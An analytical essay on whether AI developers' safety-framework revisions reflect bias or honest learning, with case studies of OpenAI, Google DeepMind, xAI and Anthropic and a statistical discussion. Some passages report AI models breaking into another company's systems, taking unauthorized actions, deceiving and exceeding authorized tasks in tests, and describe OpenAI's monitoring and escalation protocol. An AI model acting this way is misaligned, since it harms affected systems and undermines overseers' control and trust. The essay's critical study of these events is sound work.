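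The recalculation is as favorable to developers as the data allow. Loosenings remain the majority unless at least 154 of the 173 additions (89%) are worth as much as a tightening. Many may not be, because even a weakly worded statement counts as a commitment. For example, a new sentence saying that a company "may consult outside experts" would count as an addition, although the company could ignore it.

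Even a firm new commitment may not make up for one that a developer has removed. Suppose a factory drops its cap on emissions and promises to publish its emissions every month. People who live nearby will know more, but they will breathe worse air unless somebody can use the figures to make the factory cut back. An added report offsets a dropped limit only if its readers are able and willing to act on it. For a safety framework, those readers might be a board that can block a release, a regulator, or employees who would resign.

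The report is sometimes worth more than the old limit. If the limit was so vague that the developer could always claim to have met it, it prevented nothing, and a detailed report at least gives critics something to argue with. One way to judge a trade is to ask which decisions the old commitment would have changed and whether the new one would change them too. A count doesn't show this, so the 48% and the 75% are best treated as the two ends of a range.

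### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a beta version from December 2023. OpenAI substantively changed 32 existing commitments, loosening 30 of them. It said its models had so far been safe to deploy because of their limitations, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a risk of severe harm. This means OpenAI rewrote its rules shortly before it expected them to start restricting what it could do.

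The most contested change lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

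These conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, a second one adds less risk, so the competitor's release makes the condition on overall risk easier to satisfy. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor sets a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared.

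OpenAI's clause is a case of strategic adaptation. OpenAI would have to wait for a competitor to act before using it, whereas Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause without waiting. But Anthropic promised to tighten its policy again if its competitors tightened theirs, and OpenAI's clause contains no such promise.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that "we may adjust our requirements". The changelog inside the framework describes the same change as clarifying a focus on marginal risk and outlining an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards", so someone who read only the changelog could easily miss that the safeguards might be reduced.

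OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework because it had changed the definition of which risks belonged there. It had adopted five criteria, including that the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and argued that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. It cited no evidence that its models had turned out to be less persuasive than it feared.

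Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation that it labelled exploratory. Since the two companies could draw on much the same public research, their different decisions suggest that the research did not settle the matter and that each decision depended largely on the company's view of what a safety framework is for.

Other parts of the revision look more like learning. OpenAI had been checking its safeguards by repeating its tests of dangerous abilities on the safeguarded model. In the revision, it called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of how well each safeguard works. That makes sense, because a model that refuses test questions may still answer a user who knows how to get around its refusals. The new assessment is also more demanding for the company.

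But OpenAI did not explain every change this well. In the beta version, it committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. Under the new version, it works with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and this is "available and feasible". Zhu found no mention of this change among the changelog's twelve items.

### Google DeepMind's two directions

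The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, mostly loosened its commitments, and the revision that followed mostly tightened them. The third version dropped the "2x" acceleration figure from its threshold for AI research and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates".

The "2x" was only an example, so its removal matters less than two other changes in the same sentence. First, the baseline was fixed and can now move. If AI speeds up research for several years, those years become part of the baseline, and the next acceleration has to be larger to stand out. Second, the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model now crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, so any warning has to come from the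 separate alerts that Google DeepMind sets below its thresholds.

Google DeepMind may have had good reasons. Anthropic also found it hard to measure the pace of AI research, and a poorly chosen number can give a false impression of precision. But Google DeepMind did not give this reason. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. Most readers would think this meant the definitions had become more exact. On Zhu's strict reading, the company said nothing about any of the seventeen loosenings in this revision.

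Google DeepMind also made real additions in the same version. Besides adding the manipulation threshold, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of advanced research models. These reviews had applied only before public releases.

The next revision came in April 2026, when version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The company now has to assess and reduce risks it could previously leave outside the framework. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The higher standard is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders a year earlier.

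Google DeepMind also made its approach to models that might undermine human control firmer. Version 3.0 described this part of the framework as "illustrative only". Under version 3.1, once a model has enough awareness of its situation and enough ability to evade basic oversight, the company will assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, but found the new governance section thin and the company still too reliant on its own judgement.

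Version 3.1 shows that a developer's revisions need not all go the same way. However, it did not restore what version 3.0 had removed, and the research threshold still refers to "historical rates". It also replaced a promise to update the framework every year with one to review it every year, which may be sensible, since a document that is working well does not need annual changes. By Zhu's strict standard, the company was still silent about all six loosenings but only two of the ten tightenings.

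### xAI and the missing explanations

xAI has revised its framework four times and has never published an account of what changed. In August 2025 it weakened several firm commitments at once. Stelling and colleagues compared the texts and found that a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases had become "we may notify". xAI also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and now only said that it might give them unredacted versions of its publications.

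Until June 2026, xAI accepted a model for deployment only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI then replaced that limit with a rule that each risk must be acceptable, with a margin of security. The old limit was so lenient that removing it may have made little difference to which models xAI could release. But outsiders could have run the test themselves, and they have no comparable way to check whether xAI considers a risk acceptable.

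xAI's reasons for any of this are unknown. It may have stopped promising outside tests because earlier ones had found nothing useful, because it could not find qualified testers, or because the tests would have delayed a release. The first would be learning, and the last would be erosion, but the published text would look the same in each case. Stelling and colleagues think that changelogs with reasons could reduce this ambiguity. They point to Anthropic's third version as evidence that a company can explain even a large loosening at length.

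When a developer explains a revision, it still has to say which commitments changed. Anthropic's account of that version ran to more than 14,000 words, but by Zhu's strict standard it left out 58 of the 86 changes. Outsiders need a list of the changes to see what needs explaining, and they need the developer's reasons to judge whether the explanation is good.

In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework with a different text but kept the version number, so the number alone doesn't reveal the change. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement dropped those that would only match them. Zhu found eight other files that developers had swapped in this way, though those changes were trivial.

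Better changelogs would not solve a deeper problem, which is that most frameworks are vague about how much risk the developer will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count.

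A stated limit on risk would give outsiders a fixed standard for judging revisions. Suppose a developer had declared that it would accept no more than a certain chance of a catastrophe each year. If new evidence showed that a safeguard was unnecessary, the developer could relax it without changing the limit, and anyone could ask whether the total risk still stayed under that limit. Without a limit, a developer that has learned that a safeguard is unnecessary can publish the same revision as one that has become willing to accept more danger.

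These developers also don't revise independently. OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added provisions that take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. They may have learned the same lesson, or one company's loosening may have made the next company's easier to defend. Either way, the three provisions are weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be.

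### Changed positions on military use

Some companies have also loosened promises outside their safety frameworks. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to apply, and that the old wording had left unclear whether it allowed beneficial national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

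In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises on February 4, 2025, the same day Google DeepMind announced its stronger security protocols. Google's leaders pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In its revised principles, Google instead promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

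Both companies won US Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025, and neither has restored its old ban. OpenAI described its change largely as better wording, while Google cited competition. Neither claimed to have learned that military AI was less dangerous than it had thought. These changes show that a company may abandon a prominent promise when its commercial and political circumstances change, but they are weak evidence of how it weighs catastrophic risk.

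## When have AI developers tightened, and what prompted it?

The written frameworks have mostly loosened, but in 2025 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held models back and slowed their training, and Anthropic refused a demand from the US military. Repeated loosening is weaker evidence of bias if the same developer becomes stricter when evidence of risk grows, though how much weaker depends on what prompted the change.

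AI developers may tighten their safety commitments from foresight, when tests or forecasts point to a danger that has not yet caused harm, or after an incident. Motivated reasoning needs evidence that is open to interpretation, as test results usually are and a break-in mostly isn't. Almost any company would add locks after a burglary, even if it had spent years persuading itself that it didn't need them. Taking a burdensome precaution on ambiguous evidence is therefore a better sign of honest judgement than taking one after an accident.

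| Case | Trigger | Cost accepted | Text or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out the weapons threshold | Stronger security and misuse filters | Conduct, under an existing rule |
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, 2026 | The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use | An official designation as a supply-chain risk | Neither: the limits stayed |
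| OpenAI slows work on its Astra model, August 2026 | A break-in by another model, and Astra's test results | Paused training, extra monitoring | Conduct; new text promised |
| Anthropic pauses some training, by September 2026 | Unauthorized actions by Claude models in tests | Some training time | Conduct |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | Conduct |
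| Anthropic finds its AI research threshold met, November 2026 | Evidence that AI had sped up its research | Few new obligations | Conduct, under an existing rule |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | A higher safety standard, amid public pressure | At least six weeks | Conduct |

The developer did not tighten its written framework in any of these cases. A count of framework revisions, such as Zhu's, therefore misses all of them and makes the two companies look laxer than they have been. But a developer can drop an unwritten practice without telling anyone, and nobody could then accuse it of breaking a commitment.

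### OpenAI's slowdown

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model it was evaluating, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

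OpenAI slowed work on Astra under an existing rule on safeguards during development, which the 2025 revision had kept. It acted before it was sure that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

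*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which should alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to stop the model's work.

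OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) called it "a fifth of the machine", but the figure isn't a share of OpenAI's total computing power.

OpenAI has explained what prompted some of these precautions. It attributes the two-week pause to the break-in, and says it added the requirement to monitor all of Astra's work with tools on August 7 because of the evidence about Astra's abilities. The pause was therefore a response to an incident, while the extra monitoring was closer to foresight, although people who had just dealt with a break-in probably read Astra's results with unusual care.

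OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Honest forecasters make such mistakes too, but this one had spared OpenAI the work of monitoring, and the company corrected it only after the break-in.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding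 systems in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but the framework gives no passing score for either test. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI had set a standard beforehand that 91.5% met, or decided that 91.5% was good enough after seeing the result.

OpenAI's written rules have changed more slowly than its conduct. In August it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which news reports called a rewrite. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and no rewritten version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, before the August announcement, to explain how its practices fit new laws. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on November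 18, covers its practices from training to deployment. Until new rules appear, outsiders can't know which of the summer's precautions OpenAI means to keep.

OpenAI's conduct also provides some evidence of loosening. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

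In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. Shelving the release was OpenAI's clearest act of foresight, because it gave up a launch based on its own tests, before the public had seen the model. However, a model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly favoured the same decision.

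### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though no incident had forced it to. It was unsure whether the model had reached the weapons threshold, and it chose the more expensive option. A team looking to justify an easy release would have found plenty to criticize in the tests.

The case is still mixed, because the looser rule on insiders from eight days earlier made the new protections easier to achieve.

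Anthropic's finding in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research is harder to interpret. METR had studied internal data and interviewed staff to see how much AI was speeding up the company's work. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. A doubling caused largely by automation is close to what Anthropic's threshold describes.

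Anthropic let outsiders examine a question on which they might contradict it, which counts in its favour. But the public can check little of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

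METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it disagrees with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. By the standard Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4, that plausibility should have been enough to declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic may simply have read the evidence differently, or it may have started to require more proof. Its narrower definition of the threshold had taken effect on July 8, a week before the date METR considered.

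The declaration had few drawbacks for Anthropic under its loosened rules, and it may even have pleased investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads its prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. Proof that research was speeding up was therefore a sign that the plan was working as well as a safety warning.

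### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first leading AI model authorized for the government's classified networks. According to researchers at Fudan University, the company maintained bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and on building it into fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that an appeals court had upheld the designation 2–1 and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

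Google and OpenAI had loosened their own military rules when much less was at stake. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms disproves the crude version of the charge, that the company gives up any limit that hurts its business. The refusal is weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, because the decision didn't depend on interpreting an ambiguous test, and people can defend a principle they see as central to their identity while still judging their own test results leniently.

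### The delay announced on November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the initial stage of training, and Anthropic moved it from November to January. News outlets described the delay in different ways. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a pause in the release, although it also says that Anthropic had pushed back training.

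Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. This pause has delayed some launches.

Anthropic wanted the delay so that it could protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

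Anthropic had paused some training only three months before the November decision to delay, after Claude models took unauthorized actions in tests. It had reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The delay, which this account treats as foresight, may therefore have applied lessons from those incidents, even if no new one had happened.

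Public pressure had also been building. A series of incidents led more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies to sign an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry credited the letter for the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. One commentator asked the companies to act "proactively" next time. Nolan recounts that by the end of November, prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

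Anthropic may have decided on the delay before most of this. Its October prospectus disclosed that training a new model was more than a month late, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). If that was the same delay, the protests and the stock market debut can't explain it, but the summer's incidents and the open letter could.

It is also unclear how much the pause set Anthropic back. Six weeks is a long time when, as Amodei points out, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic may not have lost much ground. Another asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that if such a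 public pause were faked, a whistleblower would be likely to expose it. The transfer of staff more likely slowed Anthropic, because those people had been building its models.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price is weak evidence that the delay did the company no commercial harm, but Amodei argues that visible safety measures help Anthropic to recruit and sometimes to win customers. If he is right, a well-publicized precaution has some commercial benefit, so we can infer less from it about how the company would act when caution brought it no credit.

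The delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as delaying each new generation until its security met a stated standard. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's February argument against pausing alone, because six weeks is short and Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic's February policy separates what the company does alone from what it recommends to everyone, and the 14-day wait follows that distinction. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model can help build its successor, while Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long. Amodei hopes to formalize the voluntary steps over time, but Anthropic had not added them to its written policy by early December.

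### Do these cases answer the charge?

Shelving a model weeks before its release and paying for heavy safeguards because of a doubt both show that unwelcome evidence can change what a developer does. A defender of the two companies would argue that motivated reasoners don't make such decisions. But a developer that responds well to a break-in or an alarming test result may still be too lenient with a borderline one.

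A critic would reply that the companies tighten only after accidents and under pressure, and will loosen again once attention fades, much as financial regulators relax their rules in good years and tighten them after a crash. The timing partly supports this. Every 2026 case above, except the refusal to the Pentagon, came within a few months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the ASL-3 decision came more than a year before the break-in, so the critic can't claim that developers never act from foresight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a middle position, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term harm to itself, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

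Even if the critic is right about the pattern, bias need not be the cause. Staff notice a needlessly strict rule because it slows their work every week, but a needlessly lenient one causes them no trouble until something goes wrong. An honest developer that fixed only the problems it happened to notice would therefore loosen its rules gradually and tighten them suddenly after accidents. It would still run too much risk between accidents, which it could avoid by looking as hard for rules that are too lenient as for rules that are too strict.

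Near misses that never became public would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. If a company tightened as much after those as after the Hugging Face break-in, publicity could not be the reason. Dated internal records could also show whether Anthropic chose its delay before or after the pressure grew, and whether OpenAI set its standard for Astra's safeguards before it saw the results.

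If OpenAI's next framework requires the monitoring it introduced in August, and the requirement survives a year without an incident, the critic's prediction will have been wrong. Anthropic will be tested sooner, in January, when it must decide whether to start pretraining. It could publish the security and alignment standard that the next model has to meet, then extend the delay if the standard isn't met, even if OpenAI is moving ahead. That would show foresight and a willingness to fall behind a competitor. If Anthropic starts on schedule without explaining what has improved, outsiders will know only that it waited six weeks.

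## How much can the direction of revisions prove?

Three quarters of the changes that Zhu found in existing commitments loosened them, but this does not by itself prove bias. The argument that it does is that honest learners meet both good and bad surprises, so a developer whose revisions nearly all go one way must be favouring the good ones. Part of this argument is a theorem, but the theorem applies to estimates. A safety commitment is a rule, and it can drift in one direction even when the estimate behind it does not.

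### Honest estimates have no expected direction

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 10% and plans to test it tomorrow. If the developer already expects the test to bring that figure down to 8% on average, it has no reason to wait and should say 8% today. So nobody can honestly hold an estimate and also expect it to fall, on average, as evidence comes in. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: the expected value of the next figure is always the present one. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the rule for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

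P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the probability of H today. The right side contains the two probabilities one could hold tomorrow, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it.

The rule fixes the average change, but not how often the estimate goes up or down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of model is dangerous, and that a dangerous type has a 50% chance of causing an incident in any given year. There is then a 95% chance that this year passes without an incident, in which case the estimate should fall to 5.3%, and a 5% chance of an incident, in which case it should rise to 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 10%. Yet the estimate will probably fall this year, and the chance that it falls five years in a row is about 90%.

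A developer that relaxed a little after every quiet year could therefore be rational, provided it was ready to reverse all of that after one bad year. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, make the same point with a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. An honest observer's estimate of his chances rises slightly after each day without a gaffe and would fall to zero after one, so if he gets through the campaign, the estimate will have risen every day.

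The rule also describes only what someone can expect before seeing the evidence, and a run of revisions in one direction can look natural once the answer is known. If the models of 2023 were much safer than their makers feared, most of the evidence since should have pointed that way, and honest estimates of their risk should mostly have fallen. A critic who cites a run of falling estimates as proof of bias is assuming that the first estimate was about right.

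### What tests of forecasters have found

Economists have used the martingale property to check whether professional forecasters are rational. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Earlier revisions to an efficient forecast should not predict later ones, because the forecaster should already have included anything predictable. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In fifty of fifty-one tests, revisions correlated positively with earlier ones, so a forecaster who had just raised a figure tended to raise it again.

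Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters absorbed news slowly, as they might if they disliked large, rapid changes. They could have done this without wanting a particular answer. For example, someone who should raise a forecast by six points, but is embarrassed to have been so wrong, may raise it by two points three times.

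A developer could easily do the same. If its first threshold was much too strict, three modest loosenings would be less awkward than a single large one. The revisions would then all go in the same direction because the developer was slow to admit an error it had already partly noticed.

Augenblick and Rabin's test uses the size of the changes as well as their direction. They measure movement by squaring each change in a stated probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest when the probability p is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. They prove that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. People who start at 50% and end up certain should therefore average a total movement of 0.25. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain moves too much. Someone who goes from 50% to certainty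 in five steps of ten points has a total movement of only 0.05.

In Augenblick and Rabin's model, too little movement in beliefs suggests that a person overweights what they already believe or underreacts to news. A person who explained away unwelcome evidence would probably leave a similarly smooth record. But one smooth record proves almost nothing, since the observer of the careful politician has one too. Under the most cautious version of Augenblick and Rabin's test, if an outsider had 20 records that start at 50%, even zero movement would be consistent with rational updating. With 200 such records, the expected total movement is 50, and a total below 14.6 would be suspicious.

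Augenblick and Rabin applied a more powerful version of the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. They found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. Nordhaus's forecasters had mostly moved too slowly, so people with no obvious stake in the answer can revise too much or too slowly.

None of these tests works on safety frameworks as developers now publish them. Augenblick and Rabin's method depends on probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.3 means the same thing in every record. They prove that for quantities without a known range, such as expected inflation, any series of estimates could be likely under some honest process. Safety frameworks are even harder to test, because the method squares the size of each change, and most changes to a framework, such as replacing "will" with "may", have no numerical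 size.

### Runs and clusters in physics

*Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation speech by Richard Feynman (1974), gives what has become the standard example of honest people drifting in one direction. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching oil drops fall, and his figure was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement came out a little higher than the one before, until the values settled at the right number. Feynman's explanation was that physicists who got a figure well above Millikan's looked for a mistake and found one, while those who got a figure close to his "didn't look so hard". They had nothing to gain from a low charge, but they were anchoring, which means judging a new result by its distance from an earlier one.

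However, the published values show a plateau followed by a jump rather than the slow drift. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Millikan published 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917, and a 1928 measurement gave the same value. In 1929 a new measurement gave 1.599, while a review still gave 1.591. A 1931 measurement gave 1.603, after which the figures scattered on both sides of the modern value, 1.602.

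The jump came from new X-ray methods. According to *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards agency NIST, physicists combined X-ray measurements of crystals with an electrical measurement and got a significantly higher charge. In the late 1930s they traced the discrepancy to the viscosity figure, which was wrong because of a subtle error by one of Millikan's students. Anchoring may have helped keep the old value in place, and the 1928 result, also from X-rays, is suspiciously close to Millikan's, but one such result is weak evidence for Feynman's account.

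The speed of light is a better-documented case. Isaac (2022) recounts in *Escape from Zanzibar* that a careful American experiment published in 1935 put it at 299,774 kilometres per second. The next three measurements Isaac lists, made with different equipment, gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. All four figures were 16 to 22 kilometres per second too low. In 1957 Raymond Birge, a physicist who had recommended one of these wrong values as the standard, reviewed eight results from six investigators using four methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as closely as their stated errors predicted. Birge suggested that an experimenter keeps looking for faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, and then stops.

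This is the uneven scrutiny that defines motivated reasoning, except that it favors an accepted number rather than a desired one. In both cases, results stayed near the anchor until a new technique moved them in a single step. An anchor produces a series of revisions in one direction only if people move away from it in small steps, as the economic forecasters did.

Anchoring therefore predicts that a developer will loosen the same commitment several times and stop once the commitment reaches a level the evidence supports. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the closest example, since two clarifications within a few months each made it harder to reach. Anchoring can't explain why a developer would loosen dozens of different commitments in one document.

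### Why a cautious rule tends to loosen

Unlike an estimate, a rule usually includes a precautionary margin, which should shrink as the developer learns more. A simple model shows how much the shrinking margin matters.

Let a developer's uncertainty about a risk follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The units are arbitrary, and higher numbers mean more danger. The developer wants safeguards strong enough for all but the worst 5% of possibilities. On a bell curve, that point lies 1.645 deviations above the mean, so the rule is:

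standard = mean + 1.645 × deviation

The first standard is 0 + 1.645 × 1 = 1.645. The developer then learns enough to halve the deviation to 0.5. The margin shrinks to 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.8225, and the new standard is the new mean plus 0.8225. The rule has loosened if the new mean is below 0.8225.

To find how likely that is, we need the average and spread of the new mean. By the martingale property, its average is the old mean, 0. The starting variance (the squared standard deviation) equals the variance that will remain plus the variance of the new mean, so the new mean has a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of √0.75, or about 0.866. The cut-off of 0.8225 is 0.95 of these standard deviations above zero, and a normal quantity falls below that point with probability of about 0.83.

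So an honest learner loosens this rule 83% of the time, even though its estimate of the risk is as likely to rise as to fall. In about a third of all cases, the estimate rises and the learner still loosens the rule, because the gain in certainty outweighs the higher estimate.

If the developer halves its uncertainty again, every quantity in the calculation also halves and the probability stays at 0.83. In this model each shift in the estimate is independent of the earlier ones, so the probability of five loosenings in a row is 0.83⁵, or about 0.39. A perfectly honest developer would therefore produce this damning-looking run about two times in five.

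Nuclear power has a real margin of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to require analyses of a reactor's emergency cooling to include a fixed margin of 2% of power, to allow for errors in measuring the reactor's power. The NRC (1999) proposed relaxing this rule because it unnecessarily restricted plants that could show their measurements were more accurate than that. Operators who installed more accurate water-flow meters could then ask to raise their licensed power, by less than 2% according to the NRC. The evidence for reducing the margin concerned the same uncertainty that the margin was there to cover.

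The same learning could also tighten a limit. In January 2004 the NRC allowed the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to raise its power from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the supplier then warned that the flowmeter might be inaccurate. In May, before using the extra power, the plant's owner asked the NRC to restore the old limit, and the NRC agreed within a week.

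### Does the record look like honest learning?

The model also predicts patterns that a biased developer would find harder to match by accident. Revisions should get smaller, with the standard falling on average by 0.82 at the first, then by 0.41, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05. Some revisions should tighten the standard, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 61%. The developer's uncertainty should also fall to one thirty-second of its original size after five halvings. If the evidence comes from independent tests of equal quality, the total amount must quadruple for each halving, so five halvings require about a thousand times the original amount.

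The steps have not obviously become smaller. In Zhu's data, developers loosened 113 commitments in the six revisions before 2026 and 117 in the six since. These counts are weak evidence of size. But Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause was probably the largest loosening by any developer, and it came almost two and a half years after the first version.

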